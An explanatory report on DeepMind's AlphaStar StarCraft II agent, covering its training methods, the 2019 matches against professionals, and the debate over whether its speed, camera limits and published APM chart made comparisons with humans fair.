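# AlphaStar: DeepMind's StarCraft II agent and the dispute over fair comparison with human players

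## StarCraft II as a test for AI, and the matches shown in January 2019

AlphaStar is a computer program that plays StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game that Blizzard Entertainment released in 2010. DeepMind, a London AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, built the program and unveiled it in a live stream on 24 January 2019. The stream showed recordings of ten games against two professional players, all of which AlphaStar had won. Later that year a retrained AlphaStar played on Battle.net, Blizzard's online matchmaking service, and reached Grandmaster, the league for roughly the top 200 players in a region. DeepMind described the retrained program in the journal *Nature* in October 2019. Because the two programs differ in training, in the limits on their play and in their results, this report calls the agents that faced the professionals in December 2018 the January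 version and the retrained program the Nature version.

### How a game works

In the usual competitive format, two players start on a map, each with a base and a few workers. Each player picks one of three races (Protoss, Terran or Zerg), which have their own units and buildings, and most professionals specialise in one. To win, a player gathers minerals and gas, puts up buildings that produce units, raises an army, and destroys every building the opponent owns (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017, *StarCraft II*). A game can last a few minutes or an hour. Both players give orders at the same time, as quickly as they can, and the game updates 22.4 times a second at the faster of its two speeds.

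Players split the work into macro and micro. Macro means managing the economy and production, such as deciding how many workers to build or when to open a second base. Micro means controlling individual units in battle, such as pulling a damaged unit back before it dies. Players have to divide their time between the two. A player with the smaller army can often win a battle through better micro.

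Fog of war and the camera both limit what a player sees. Fog of war hides everything out of sight of the player's own units and buildings, so a player has to send a unit to see what the opponent is doing (scouting) and then remember what it found. Even where there is no fog, a human sees only one screenful of the map in detail, plus a coarse overview in the corner, and must move the camera to follow events elsewhere. This takes a lot of a player's effort. In the human games that Vinyals and colleagues collected, moving the camera was the most common action, at 43% of the total.

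A program can avoid using the camera by reading the raw interface, a direct data feed that lists every visible unit with its position, health and other properties. Fog of war still applies. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues wrote that using this interface counts as "cheating" in comparisons with humans because it supplies so much extra information. The January version of AlphaStar used the raw interface in all ten of its recorded games.

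### Why the game was hard for a learning program

A program that learns to play needs a policy, which is a function that turns what the agent has observed into probabilities over its possible actions. Here the function is a neural network, written π_θ(a|s): the probability of action a given observations s, where θ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Reinforcement learning tunes those weights by trial and error. The agent plays and receives a numerical reward, and the training algorithm raises the probability of actions that led to better results than expected. What it tries to maximise is the return,

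G_t = r_{t+1} + γ r_{t+2} + γ² r_{t+3} + …,

where r is the reward at each step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

In StarCraft II the reward that matters is 1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss, and the agent receives it only once, after thousands of steps. If a bad choice of building in the second minute loses a battle in the twelfth, the agent gets no signal in between that the choice was the mistake. Discounting weakens the signal further. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a win 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004 now.

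StarCraft II is also difficult because an agent has so many possible actions. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the post that accompanied the stream, gives an average of about 10^26 legal actions at every step. DeepMind's 2017 figure was about 10^8, for point-and-click commands on a small screen, so the count depends heavily on how one represents an action. With either number, an agent that starts by acting at random will almost never complete the sequence of gathering, building, training and attacking that leads to a first win it could learn from.

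Because some information is hidden, the same view of the map fits many different enemy armies. No single strategy is best, either. An early attack tends to beat a player who has spent everything on the economy, that player outgrows a cautious defender, and a cautious defender can hold off the early attack. DeepMind compared this to rock-paper-scissors. It is a particular problem for self-play, in which an agent trains against current or past copies of itself. An agent that practises only against its latest copy can learn paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, then rock again, and end up no stronger than when it started.

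### From the 2016 project to the January version

DeepMind and Blizzard announced their joint project on 4 November 2016. Oriol Vinyals (2016), who would co-lead the AlphaStar work, said in *DeepMind and Blizzard to release StarCraft II as an AI research environment* that DeepMind was "still a long way" from challenging a professional. He also said that agents must keep within human limits on actions per minute (APM), the usual measure of a player's speed, since fast control need not show any intelligence. Most earlier bots controlled each unit separately and, by DeepMind's account, kept up thousands or even tens of thousands of APM, compared with hundreds for professionals. Yet amateurs could still beat the best of these bots.

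In August 2017, Vinyals, Gaffney and Ewalds announced the release of 65,000 anonymised replays of human games and software for connecting programs to StarCraft II. They promised more than half a million replays within weeks (*DeepMind and Blizzard open StarCraft II as an AI research environment*, 2017).

In their first experiments, DeepMind's researchers trained agents with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm and three network designs, giving each run 600 million steps of practice against the easiest built-in opponent. No agent learned to win a single game. The most successful of those trained on wins and losses lifted Terran buildings, which can fly, out of reach until the 30-minute limit produced a tie. Those rewarded with the game's running score mostly left their first workers mining and built nothing. *Applying supervised and reinforcement learning methods to create neural-network-based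 agents* (2021) estimates that a new human player usually needs several hours' experience of games of this kind to beat the "Medium" opponent, which is harder than the one these agents faced.

Progress after that was quick and mostly out of public view. Rick Korzekwa of AI Impacts, a group that studies AI progress, writes in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (2019) that Vinyals showed videos on 3 November 2018 of an agent that could beat the hardest built-in opponent. When asked whether people could play it that day, Vinyals answered that it was "still a bit early in the research". The agent beat a professional for the first time less than six weeks later.

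The January version got past the problem of the first win by starting from human play. In the first stage of training, supervised learning, DeepMind gave the network situations from human replays and adjusted its weights to make the human's actual choice more probable. The resulting agent could run an economy and fight. It won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which DeepMind placed at around gold, a middling league for humans. GamesBeat's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match* says DeepMind rated the imitation agent platinum, one league higher.

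The network processed the raw interface's list of units with a transformer, a design that relates every item in a list to every other. A memory component called an LSTM carried information from one step to the next. The output stage then built each action in parts, with each part depending on the earlier ones, and used a mechanism that could select particular units from the list.

In the second stage DeepMind put copies of this agent into a league, where they played one another and improved by reinforcement learning. At intervals DeepMind branched new competitors off existing ones and froze the originals, which stayed in the league as opponents. New agents therefore had to remain able to beat old strategies, which guarded against cycling through the same strategies repeatedly. Agents also had different goals. One might have to beat a particular rival, while another had to beat a range of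 rivals and build more of a certain unit. Early agents favoured risky rushes, for example with Dark Templar, which are invisible to most enemy units. Later agents gave these up for steadier plans, such as building more workers than usual, or sacrificing two Oracles (flying raiders) to disrupt the opponent's economy.

The league ran for 14 days, and each agent trained on 16 of Google's TPUs, which are chips designed for neural networks. In that time an agent played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft II. DeepMind, as quoted by Korzekwa, converted the 200 years into about ten million games of ten minutes each and cautioned that many agents played less. A finished agent needed only one desktop graphics card to play.

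DeepMind then had to choose which agents to send. With circular strategies, the agent with the most wins may have a glaring weakness against one particular rival, so DeepMind used what game theorists call a Nash mixture. Let P_ij be the probability that agent i beats agent j, and suppose that one picks agent i with probability p_i. Leaving ties aside, the mixture is a Nash mixture if

Σ_i p_i P_ij ≥ ½ for every agent j in the league,

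so that no member of the league can expect to beat it more than half the time. In rock-paper-scissors the answer is a third each. David Silver, the project's other leader, described the choice on the stream as the "least exploitable set of five agents", in the report by Synced's *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019). The guarantee reaches only as far as the league does. A human with a trick that no agent in the league had tried is not covered by it.

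### The eleven games

All eleven games were Protoss against Protoss on one map, Catalyst, in version 4.6.2 of the game, which was already somewhat out of date. DeepMind described the December matches as taking place "under professional match conditions" and without restrictions on the game. That description is fair with respect to the rules, but the matches covered only one of the six possible pairings of races. DeepMind said it used a single race to shorten training and make its internal results less noisy. It also said the same method would work for any race, but did not test this with the January version. The professionals faced a different agent in every game, so learning one opponent's habits was of limited use against the next.

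The first opponent, on 12 December 2018, was Dario Wünsch, a German professional who plays as TLO for the esports organisation Team Liquid. AlphaStar won 5–0. TLO normally plays Zerg, but he played this match as Protoss after about a hundred practice games. DeepMind rated him a Grandmaster-level Protoss player. According to Synced, he considered himself "not pro level" but probably within the top percentile of all players. The match is therefore better evidence of how AlphaStar would do against a very strong amateur than against a professional at full strength.

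The agents won with unusual play. They repeatedly attacked up ramps and neglected to wall off their base early on, as PCGamesN noted, and they built far more workers than a human would. One relied on masses of Disruptors, whose explosive shots harm friendly and enemy units alike, and damaged its own army with them, according to the match report *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019). TLO was still impressed and said the agent had shown "strategies I hadn't thought of before".

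Grzegorz Komincz, a Polish player known as MaNa, was a much better test. He specialises in Protoss, and *DeepMind AI thrashes human professionals at video game StarCraft II* (Stokel-Walker, 2019) gives his world ranking as 13th and TLO's as 44th. The agents had also improved. *How DeepMind's AI defeated top players at StarCraft II* (The Next Web, 2019) reports that those that played TLO had trained for seven days. DeepMind trained the league for another week before the second match. Korzekwa calculated from DeepMind's published data that the agents MaNa faced had beaten the TLO agents in 94% of their training games.

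On 19 December AlphaStar won 5–0 again, this time doing much of the damage in battle. In one game the two sides had almost equal resources until AlphaStar pulled ahead through its control of Stalkers, mobile ranged units that can learn to teleport short distances. In Korzekwa's account of the decisive fight in the second game, AlphaStar killed MaNa's most vulnerable units first, lifted others off the ground to disable them, and attacked the workers once most of the army was gone. The main complaint against the result became how fast AlphaStar did all this and whether any human could have done the same. MaNa said the games showed "how much my gameplay relies on forcing mistakes". When viewers complained that MaNa had played badly, TLO replied on Twitter that it is very hard to face an opponent that "plays completely different than a human" (reproduced in Fortune, 2019).

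DeepMind kept both results secret until the stream on 24 January, which more than 55,000 people watched. Silver told viewers that this was the first AI "able to defeat a professional player". MaNa then played an eleventh game, live, against a new prototype that had to move a camera as a human does and could see and act only within the camera's current view. It had trained for seven days, and GamesBeat estimated its experience at closer to 20 years of play than 200.

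MaNa won. He scouted carefully, saw that the prototype was massing Stalkers, and built Immortals, heavy walkers that are the standard counter to them. He also kept harassing the prototype's base with a Warp Prism, a flying transport, and each time the prototype marched its army home to deal with a small threat. One forum member who had watched the replay argued, commenting on *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, that the prototype had been ahead in both income and army after a successful early raid. It then failed to split its Stalkers to trap the transport, and queued up another Oracle, which cannot shoot at flying units. Korzekwa calls this "a blatant failure of the AI to manage its units sensibly".

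Professionals had always beaten StarCraft bots in much this way, by finding something that provoked a bad response and repeating it. One game was not enough to show whether the agent lost because of the camera, the shorter training or a flaw common to all the agents. DeepMind released the replays of all eleven games, and people immediately began arguing about how fair the first ten had been.

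## The dispute over speed, precision and the camera, 2019

In its January post, DeepMind wrote that the results suggested AlphaStar had won its ten games through better decisions rather than faster clicking, faster reactions or the raw interface. As evidence on clicking speed, the post included a chart of mean APM in the matches, which was 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO. Many viewers, who had just watched AlphaStar control Stalkers on three fronts at once, did not believe it was the slowest of the three players.

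### What the chart of averages left out

APM counts every command, useful or not. In 2017 Vinyals and colleagues reported that human players typically range from 30 to 300 APM, with professionals often spiking above 500, so TLO's mean of 678 over whole games should have looked odd. He reached it with rapid-fire hotkeys, which repeat a command while the player holds the key down, and with key bindings that move units in and out of control groups (sets of units assigned to a key). Korzekwa notes that a player who changes the computer's settings can get over 100 repeats a second from a held key, or 6,000 APM.

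MaNa's average included a lot of spam, meaning clicks and key presses that change nothing. Korzekwa split the second game against MaNa into five-second intervals and found that MaNa peaked at 615 APM and AlphaStar at 495. MaNa reached his peak early in the game while switching between his workers and his main building without giving either an order, perhaps to warm up his fingers, whereas AlphaStar reached its peak in the fight that probably decided the game, mostly through combat orders that needed precise timing. Korzekwa also played one game full of pointless clicks, averaging 130 APM, and one normal game, averaging 50, and did about equally well in both.

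Effective actions per minute (EPM) excludes spam, meaning actions that change nothing. But average EPM can still hide spikes. An agent that does little while its economy grows and then issues eight or ten precise orders a second in battle will have a modest average.

On 29 January DeepMind added a clarification to the chart's caption, attributing TLO's figure to the hotkeys and key bindings and conceding that AlphaStar's "effective APM bursts are sometimes higher than both players". It kept the sentence in the post that credited AlphaStar's success to its decisions rather than its click rate. MaNa, answering questions online after the stream, attributed AlphaStar's victories to mechanics, because it had won whenever the two armies were about the same size and the games had contained few crucial decisions.

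### How the January caps allowed bursts

DeepMind had in fact capped the January version's speed. Vinyals gave the limits the day after the stream:

| Period | Cap in APM | Actions allowed in the period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 seconds | 600 | 50 |
| 15 seconds | 400 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 320 | 160 |
| 60 seconds | 300 | 300 |

The software ignored any action beyond these limits. Vinyals said that the numbers came from human statistics and that DeepMind had consulted TLO and Blizzard.

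The caps were looser over shorter periods, so the agent could save actions for a battle. It was limited to 300 actions a minute, but could take 50 of them in five seconds. No cap covered a shorter period, so, as one viewer pointed out, it could take all 50 in one second and none in the next four. Viewers also saw figures above 1,000 APM on the screen. Vinyals explained that the game's counter counts some commands more than once.

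Human statistics were a poor guide for setting a fair limit on the agent's speed. People do reach 600 actions per minute (APM) for five seconds, but largely by holding keys down and switching between control groups. A program that reads the raw interface doesn't need to do either and never misses the unit it targets, so it can use the same allowance to issue up to 50 precise orders in that time.

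DeepMind's reaction time figure of 350 milliseconds was also an average. Silver broke it down into about 250 milliseconds between observations of the game, 50 for the network to compute an action, and 50 for communication with the game. The network set the delay before each observation, so some reactions were much faster than the average.

### The spam-click theory and the replies to it

In a blog post that Boing Boing summarised, Aleksi Pietikäinen argued that AlphaStar had played with superhuman speed and precision, that DeepMind had failed to restrict it as claimed, and that DeepMind most likely knew this. According to one reader's summary of the post, AlphaStar sustained more than 1,000 actions per minute for five seconds at a time, while the fastest human can sustain 500 for a second or two.

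Pietikäinen also guessed at the cause. AlphaStar first learned by imitating replays of human games, and human players spam pointless clicks. Under a strict cap, an agent with this habit would waste much of its allowance and have little left for fighting. DeepMind would then have had to loosen the cap, and in later training the agent would have learned to use the extra allowance for real orders in battle.

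Some of what Vinyals said fits this theory. He confirmed that the agents spammed move commands, which he attributed to imitation, and he said that early agents trained with very low APM "did not micro at all". But he did not give spam as the reason for the caps, and readers found weaknesses in the theory. Pointless clicks don't help win battles, so the agent must have kept the habit in quiet periods and dropped it when fighting. DeepMind could also have tackled the problem fairly easily, by deleting ineffective clicks from the replays or subtracting a tiny amount of reward for each click. The Nature version is another reason for doubt, because it too started from human replays but reached Grandmaster under a much tighter cap on bursts.

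People who write StarCraft bots disputed that speed fully explained AlphaStar's wins. An administrator of their online community wrote that bots on its ladder had played at 70,000 APM or more and still lost to opponents that made better decisions. Good micro also requires knowing when to engage, which unit to attack first and where to retreat, and bot makers had worked on those problems for ten years without getting close to a professional's level. Speed alone was therefore not enough to beat MaNa, but the critics argued that AlphaStar might not have beaten him without it, and there was no slower agent with equally good judgment that could have shown otherwise.

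A former semi-professional player questioned whether fast micro was an unfair advantage. The player argued that humans can physically click that fast, as MaNa's control-group switching shows, but are slower in battle because they have to work out what to do, and that professionals differ from amateurs mainly in working this out faster. A reader replied that a large army of Stalkers is not supposed to beat a large army of Immortals. If perfect control reverses that result, a player no longer needs to scout the opponent and adapt, abilities that people had hoped the game would test. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Canaan, Salge and colleagues, 2019) reports another defence from a writer named Huang, who argued that because DeepMind wants methods that solve real-world problems, it is good that the agent found a strategy that exploits its strengths.

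### Whether DeepMind misled people knowingly

On LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, the argument turned to DeepMind's honesty. One commenter called the chart deliberately deceptive, arguing that people at DeepMind must have known StarCraft well enough to see that the comparison was misleading, yet the post still displayed it prominently. The commenter hoped there was an innocent explanation, but without one saw a bad sign for the future of AI governance.

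Another commenter thought DeepMind had more likely made an honest mistake. DeepMind said it had consulted TLO about the caps, and TLO could easily have denied this if it were false. It had also been open about other limitations, such as the single race, the single map and the view of the whole map, so it had little reason to hide this one. Someone replied that DeepMind had received a lot of favourable publicity.

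One defence of the caps themselves was that DeepMind needed something easy to measure, and that which superhuman abilities count as unfair is partly a matter of taste. For example, it is debatable whether AlphaStar would have an unfair advantage if it won by keeping an exact count of the enemy's units and their health, and so choosing slightly better units to build. A critic replied that the complaint was about the chart, not the caps. In this critic's view, experts cannot tell from average APM whether AlphaStar won through micro, but non-experts will reliably conclude that it did not, and DeepMind could have foreseen this. The critics softened their claims about intent somewhat. One suggested "knowingly misleading" as a better description than "intentionally deceptive", since the people who noticed the problem may have had no power to change the post.

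None of this shows what anyone at DeepMind intended. A plan to deceive is less likely because the original text said that AlphaStar's actions "may be more precise" than the professionals', and the clarification came within five days. But the clarification undermined the chart, and DeepMind kept the conclusion it had used the chart to support.

### Korzekwa's count of combat speed

Korzekwa tried to settle the factual question by comparing AlphaStar with fast humans only during combat. He asked StarCraft players on Reddit to name the fastest professionals, and found 51 tournament replays that included at least one of them. He used 15 of these, because some files were too old to open, others repeated a player, map or pairing of races, and he stopped when he seemed to have enough. For each player he recorded the three highest five-second peaks, watched them in the replay to see whether the player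 was mainly fighting, and then added two to four more intervals of combat.

Outside combat, the professionals often peaked at 550 to 600 APM. In combat, most peaks fell between 200 and 350, though some were much higher. The highest combat peaks included spam or orders to build units as well as fighting. Serral, then a top Zerg player, reached 600 APM in one ten-second burst, but about a third of those actions came from holding down keys to produce units. Korzekwa was not confident that any human had exceeded 400 to 450 APM on combat orders alone. One player won a game with a combat peak of only 215.

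In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged more than 400 actions per minute (APM) during 14 five-second stretches of combat, and more than 500 during six of them. It reached nearly 500 APM or more in every game it won. Korzekwa concluded that its speed advantage was large enough "to have substantially influenced the match".

The study has limits, most of which Korzekwa points out. Reddit users chose the players, and a self-described non-expert decided what counted as combat. The software that measured APM also seemed to misplace events by a few seconds, which matters when the intervals are five seconds long. The study's figures for AlphaStar are far below Pietikäinen's, possibly because the two counted actions differently. Still, the gap between 200–350 and 500 is wide, and AlphaStar's 500 included no misclicks. The study makes it hard to maintain that click rate played no part, but it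 does not show whether AlphaStar would have lost at human speed.

### The camera, and why the prototype lost

The raw interface also let the January version see the whole map without moving the camera, an advantage that is harder to measure. This made it easier to control units in several places at once, which Korzekwa says AlphaStar did "to great effect" against MaNa. DeepMind argued that the agents still focused on one area at a time, because they switched between areas about 30 times a minute, much like MaNa and TLO. But a human must use actions for every switch, and the agents did not. Vinyals said that a game took about 1,000 actions without camera moves and would take two to three times as many with them, so leaving the camera out also saved computing power.

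DeepMind based its claim that the interface made little difference on two new agents, one using the raw interface and one using a camera. After seven days of training, the camera agent was almost as strong as the other. It passed 7,000 on DeepMind's internal estimate of MMR, Blizzard's skill rating, which put it above both professionals. MaNa then beat the camera prototype in the live game.

Korzekwa considers three explanations: the agent could not cope with the camera, it had trained for too little time, or all the agents had flaws that a skilled human could find within a few games. He mainly suspects the first two. The prototype seemed less likely than earlier agents to split its army, as one might expect of a player that can no longer see both groups at once. It had also trained for only half as long as the agents that won in December.

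DeepMind's internal ratings fit badly with both of these explanations, because they put a camera agent with seven days of training about level with the agents that had beaten MaNa 5–0. If the ratings are right, neither the camera nor the short training explains the loss. Wrong ratings, though, would be no evidence that the raw interface was unimportant. Internal ratings may be a poor guide to play against humans, which would favour the third explanation. The games that people played against AlphaStar online that summer also favour it, since Korzekwa saw similar blunders in them. But the loss was a single game, and Silver said it was hard to know why AlphaStar had lost it.

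### The limits on the Nature version

DeepMind tightened the limits before letting AlphaStar play on Battle.net because, Scientific American reported, it wanted "a fairer contest". In the *Nature* paper, *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues give the new cap as 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. This is equivalent to 264 a minute, only 12% below the old cap of 300. The limit for a five-second burst fell much further, from 50 actions to 22, and camera moves now counted towards it.

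These are agent actions, which differ from the actions on the game's counter. As DeepMind explained in October, one agent action can combine a selection of units, an ability and a target, and so count as up to three in the game. The cap therefore corresponds to at most about 792 in-game APM. That sounds high, but the paper also compares the final agents with human players on Battle.net. It states that AlphaStar's peaks were substantially lower than humans', so the lower figures for each race should be AlphaStar's:

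| Race | AlphaStar: mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum | Humans: mean | 99.9th percentile | Maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terran | 200 | 554 | 755 | 260 | 789 | 890 |
| Protoss | 205 | 537 | 621 | 234 | 907 | 1,814 |
| Zerg | 259 | 823 | 1,192 | 317 | 1,663 | 4,199 |

The Zerg agent went above 792, probably by repeating commands, since the cap covers only non-duplicate actions. *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023), a later paper on training StarCraft II agents from recorded games, describes a setting that lets an agent repeat some actions up to four times in one game step, as a human can by pressing a key very fast. Zerg players do this often, as in Serral's burst.

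The human peaks in this table contain the same kind of spam that distorted the January chart, so AlphaStar could stay below them and still be faster than humans in combat. However, when Korzekwa looked at replays of online games against opponents that players believed to be AlphaStar, he found no peak above 380 APM, which is within the range he had found for humans, and the highest peaks did not occur in combat. He had not analysed these games as carefully as the earlier ones.

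The Nature version took about 110 milliseconds to act on what it saw, and it waited 370 milliseconds on average before looking again. Its response therefore took about 110 milliseconds if something happened just before a look, and about 480 on average if it happened just after. Canaan and colleagues describe a similar problem with OpenAI's agents for the game Dota 2. The agents' reaction time of 200 milliseconds was in theory comparable to a human's, but they interrupted spells with timing that looked impossible for a person.

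The camera restricted the agent, but it did not match a human's screen. For enemy units outside the camera's view, the agent received only their owner, type and position, and it could place buildings only within the view. But it could select any set of its own units anywhere on the map. It could also target distant points more accurately than a human can, though its aim within the view was coarser than a human's. It also received information that humans have to remember or work out, such as an enemy unit's armour upgrades and the time until its next attack. Vinyals and colleagues write that the agent did not seem to exploit these advantages, because it had learned from human play. Korzekwa's observations cast some doubt on this. He had never known a high-level player to play without control groups, but the suspected AlphaStar accounts used none, and an agent that can select any of its units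 directly does not need them.

DeepMind also measured how the limits affected performance. With the camera, agents trained only on human replays won fewer games against the built-in Elite opponent. The action cap did not change these agents' strength, which suggests that it allowed a human pace of play. Agents that went on to reinforcement learning were considerably weaker with a lower cap. They were also weaker with a higher cap, which surprised the researchers, who suggested that agents allowed more actions had perfected micro instead of learning varied strategies. This is some evidence against the idea that more speed always helps, but it comes from short training runs on one map, with Protoss on both sides, and DeepMind tested the agents against other agents. It does not show how much the January bursts helped against MaNa.

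### Who judged the terms fair

DeepMind said that a professional player, TLO, had approved the new conditions. In a statement for the paper, TLO wrote that AlphaStar had excellent and precise control but "doesn't feel superhuman". He added that with the limited camera it no longer caught everything when he attacked in several places, and that playing it felt very different from January. TLO was one of the few people who could compare the two versions, because he had played both. He was also an author of the paper, as is openly disclosed in it, and DeepMind had consulted him on the January caps that many players rejected. MaNa and Diego Schwimer, a professional known as Kelazhur, were not authors, though both had advised the team. MaNa said that the caps and the camera "now make for compelling games" and that he could still spot weaknesses. Schwimer said that AlphaStar had the speed and reflexes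 of the best professionals.

The paper acknowledges that no definition of fairness in real-time matches between humans and computers is generally accepted. Canaan and colleagues go further and argue that a completely fair comparison is impossible. They reason that each limit on a program removes one difference, but others remain until the program is close to human in body, mind and social setting. In *Considerations for comparing video-game AI agents with humans*, Madan proposes the more modest aim of looking for adaptive reasoning and new strategies, since it is no surprise that a computer has faster reactions and better precision than a person.

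DeepMind's David Choi, who helped design AlphaStar's interface, made a similar argument in a 2020 thesis. He argued that fairness matters because it keeps researchers working on the right problem. Chess with no time limit becomes a much simpler problem of brute-force search, and chess with a microsecond per game becomes an exercise in writing fast code. Both versions follow the rules of chess but lose most of what made the game interesting to study. By that standard, the January version's bursts were a problem even if no human opponent had complained, because they let an agent win battles with less of the planning and scouting that DeepMind had chosen StarCraft to study.

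## How the Nature version was trained, and how it reached Grandmaster

For the Nature version, DeepMind trained new agents under the tighter limits on speed and camera, with one neural network for each race. It reused none of the January agents. The new agents again learned first by imitating human games and then by playing in a league. The main change was that DeepMind now kept some agents in the league only to expose the weaknesses of others.

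### Imitating human players

Each network has 139 million weights but uses only 55 million of them to play. The rest are used during training to estimate how the game is going. The network still reads the list of units with a transformer, carries memory forward with an LSTM and builds each action in parts. The *Nature* paper by Vinyals and colleagues also introduces scatter connections, which put the network's description of each unit at that unit's position on a map grid, so that the network can combine information about units and terrain. To measure how much the parts contributed, DeepMind added them one at a time to a basic network trained only on replays. The basic network never beat the built-in Elite opponent. It won 7% of games once it could choose how long to wait between actions, 36% with the mechanism for selecting particular units, 71% with the transformer, and 87% with scatter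 connections.

The 971,000 replays came from games by players with an MMR above 3,500, the top 22%. Humans in the same position follow very different plans, so the position alone doesn't show which plan a player is following. DeepMind therefore also gave the network a summary of the player's strategy, which the paper calls z. This summary lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and everything the player had built or researched by the end of the game. DeepMind blanked out z in a tenth of cases so that the network also learned to play without it.

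DeepMind then trained the network further on 16,000 games won by players rated above 6,200. In Protoss against Protoss, this raised its win rate against the Elite opponent from 87% to 96%. The resulting agents, which had learned only by copying human play, earned Battle.net ratings of 3,947 as Terran, 3,607 as Protoss and 3,544 as Zerg. Their average rating, 3,699, was higher than those of 84% of ranked players.

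The Nature paper gives little detail on how DeepMind prepared the replays, which can matter a lot. *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers at the Chinese company Tencent rebuilt AlphaStar's methods. Their imitation agent won 68% of games against the Elite opponent when they used the replays as they were, and 85% after they gave rare commands more weight and very common ones less.

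### Learning from wins and losses

In the second stage, the agents played one another and learned from a reward for the final result of each game. DeepMind did not discount this reward, so a win counted in full however many steps away it was. The training algorithm still had to determine which of several thousand actions had contributed to the result.

The value function is the part of the network that estimates the final result from the current position, and training judges each action against this estimate. The estimate is poor when half the information is hidden. An agent may attack sensibly and lose to an army it could not see, and training would then discourage a sound attack. During training, DeepMind gave the value function both players' observations so that it could rate such a position as already bad. The policy, which chooses the actions, never received the opponent's observations,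 and the finished agent does not use the value function. In a test against a fixed set of opponents, agents trained this way won 82% of games, compared with 22% for agents whose value function received only their own observations.

Another difficulty was that the agents learned from games played by slightly older copies of themselves. Standard corrections for this compare how likely the old and new policies are to take each action, and they discard much of the information when there are so many possible actions. DeepMind kept one such correction, V-trace, for updating the policy, but updated the value function without any correction. It also added a new method, the upgoing policy update (UPGO), which learns from stretches of play that went better than expected even if the agent later lost. UPGO replaces the final result with an "upgoing return":

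G_t = r_t + G_{t+1} if the next action turned out at least as well as expected,

G_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) otherwise,

where r_t is the reward at step t and V(s_{t+1}) is the estimated value of the next position. Suppose that two good moves raise the estimate from 0 to 0.3 and then to 0.5, after which a blunder drops it to −0.6 and the agent loses. If training used only the final result, it would discourage all three moves. With UPGO the first two moves get a return of 0.5, the value of the position just before the blunder. That is more than the estimate before either move, so training encourages both, and it still discourages the blunder. In the same kind of test, agents won 49% of games with V-trace alone, 73% with the uncorrected value updates as well, and 82% with UPGO added.

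None of this helps an agent find a strategy that it has stopped trying. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it builds a few aircraft, it will do worse at first because it does not yet know how to use them, so trial and error steers it away from aircraft before it can learn. DeepMind used the human games to prevent this. Throughout training, agents were penalized for moving away from the probabilities of the imitation policy. The main agents also played some of their games with a z taken from a human replay, and got extra reward for following it. One reward depended on how many changes would turn the agent's build order into the human's, and others on how far the two differed in what they had built and researched. Each reward was active only a quarter of the time, which left the agent room to depart from the human plan.

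### Choosing opponents

In plain self-play, an agent can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. A known remedy is fictitious self-play, in which the agent trains against all its past copies with equal probability. In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture of strategies converges to a Nash equilibrium. But *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that the agent then plays many games against much weaker opponents, from which it learns little.

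DeepMind's answer was prioritised fictitious self-play, which takes account of how often the agent beats each opponent. Agent A meets opponent B with probability

f(P[A beats B]) / Σ_C f(P[A beats C]),

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. By default f(x) = (1 − x)^p, which favours the hardest opponents, and more strongly so for a larger p. The alternative, f(x) = x(1 − x), favours opponents of about the agent's own strength. With three candidates, and p = 2, the shares of games are:

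| A's chance of beating the opponent | Equal shares | f(x) = (1 − x)² | f(x) = x(1 − x) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Under the default rule, the first row's value is (1 − 0.9)², or 0.01. The three values add up to 0.01 + 0.25 + 0.64 = 0.90, so the first row's share is 0.01/0.90, or about 1%.

The difference is much greater in a large league. Suppose an agent beats 899 opponents 95% of the time but beats one newcomer, which exploits a weakness in its play, only 10% of the time. If it played every opponent equally often, it would meet the newcomer once in 900 games, and those losses would barely affect its overall win rate. With the default rule and p = 2, it would meet the newcomer in about a quarter of its games. But an agent that almost always loses learns little, so DeepMind used the x(1 − x) rule for main agents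 that were struggling and for some of the exploiters' games. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) still uses the method to pick opponents for its self-play games.

### The league and its exploiters

DeepMind had found that even fictitious self-play did not produce strong agents. In its October post, DeepMind compared the solution to a player who practises with friends. A good practice partner doesn't need to beat everyone, only to show the player where the weaknesses are. The league had twelve agents in training, all starting from the imitation policy:

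| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Opponents | 35% self-play; 50% all saved players; 15% past main exploiters and old main agents it can no longer beat | Current main agents, plus older copies of them when it wins under 20% of games | All saved players |
| When a frozen copy joins the league | Every 2 billion steps | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After beating every saved player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps |
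| Return to the imitation policy | Never | Each time a copy joins | 25% chance each time a copy joins |

A main exploiter looks for flaws in the current main agents, while a league exploiter looks for a strategy that no saved player can counter. Either can succeed with a trick that a sensible opponent would easily defeat, because it only has to find a weakness. Once a copy of an exploiter is in the league, the main agents keep playing against it until they learn to beat it. Resetting exploiters to the imitation policy makes them look for something new instead of refining the same trick. Han and colleagues worked out from the published figures that main exploiters were reset about every 24 hours and league exploiters about every two days. Within one such period, an exploiter could become a serious opponent for main agents that had trained for weeks.

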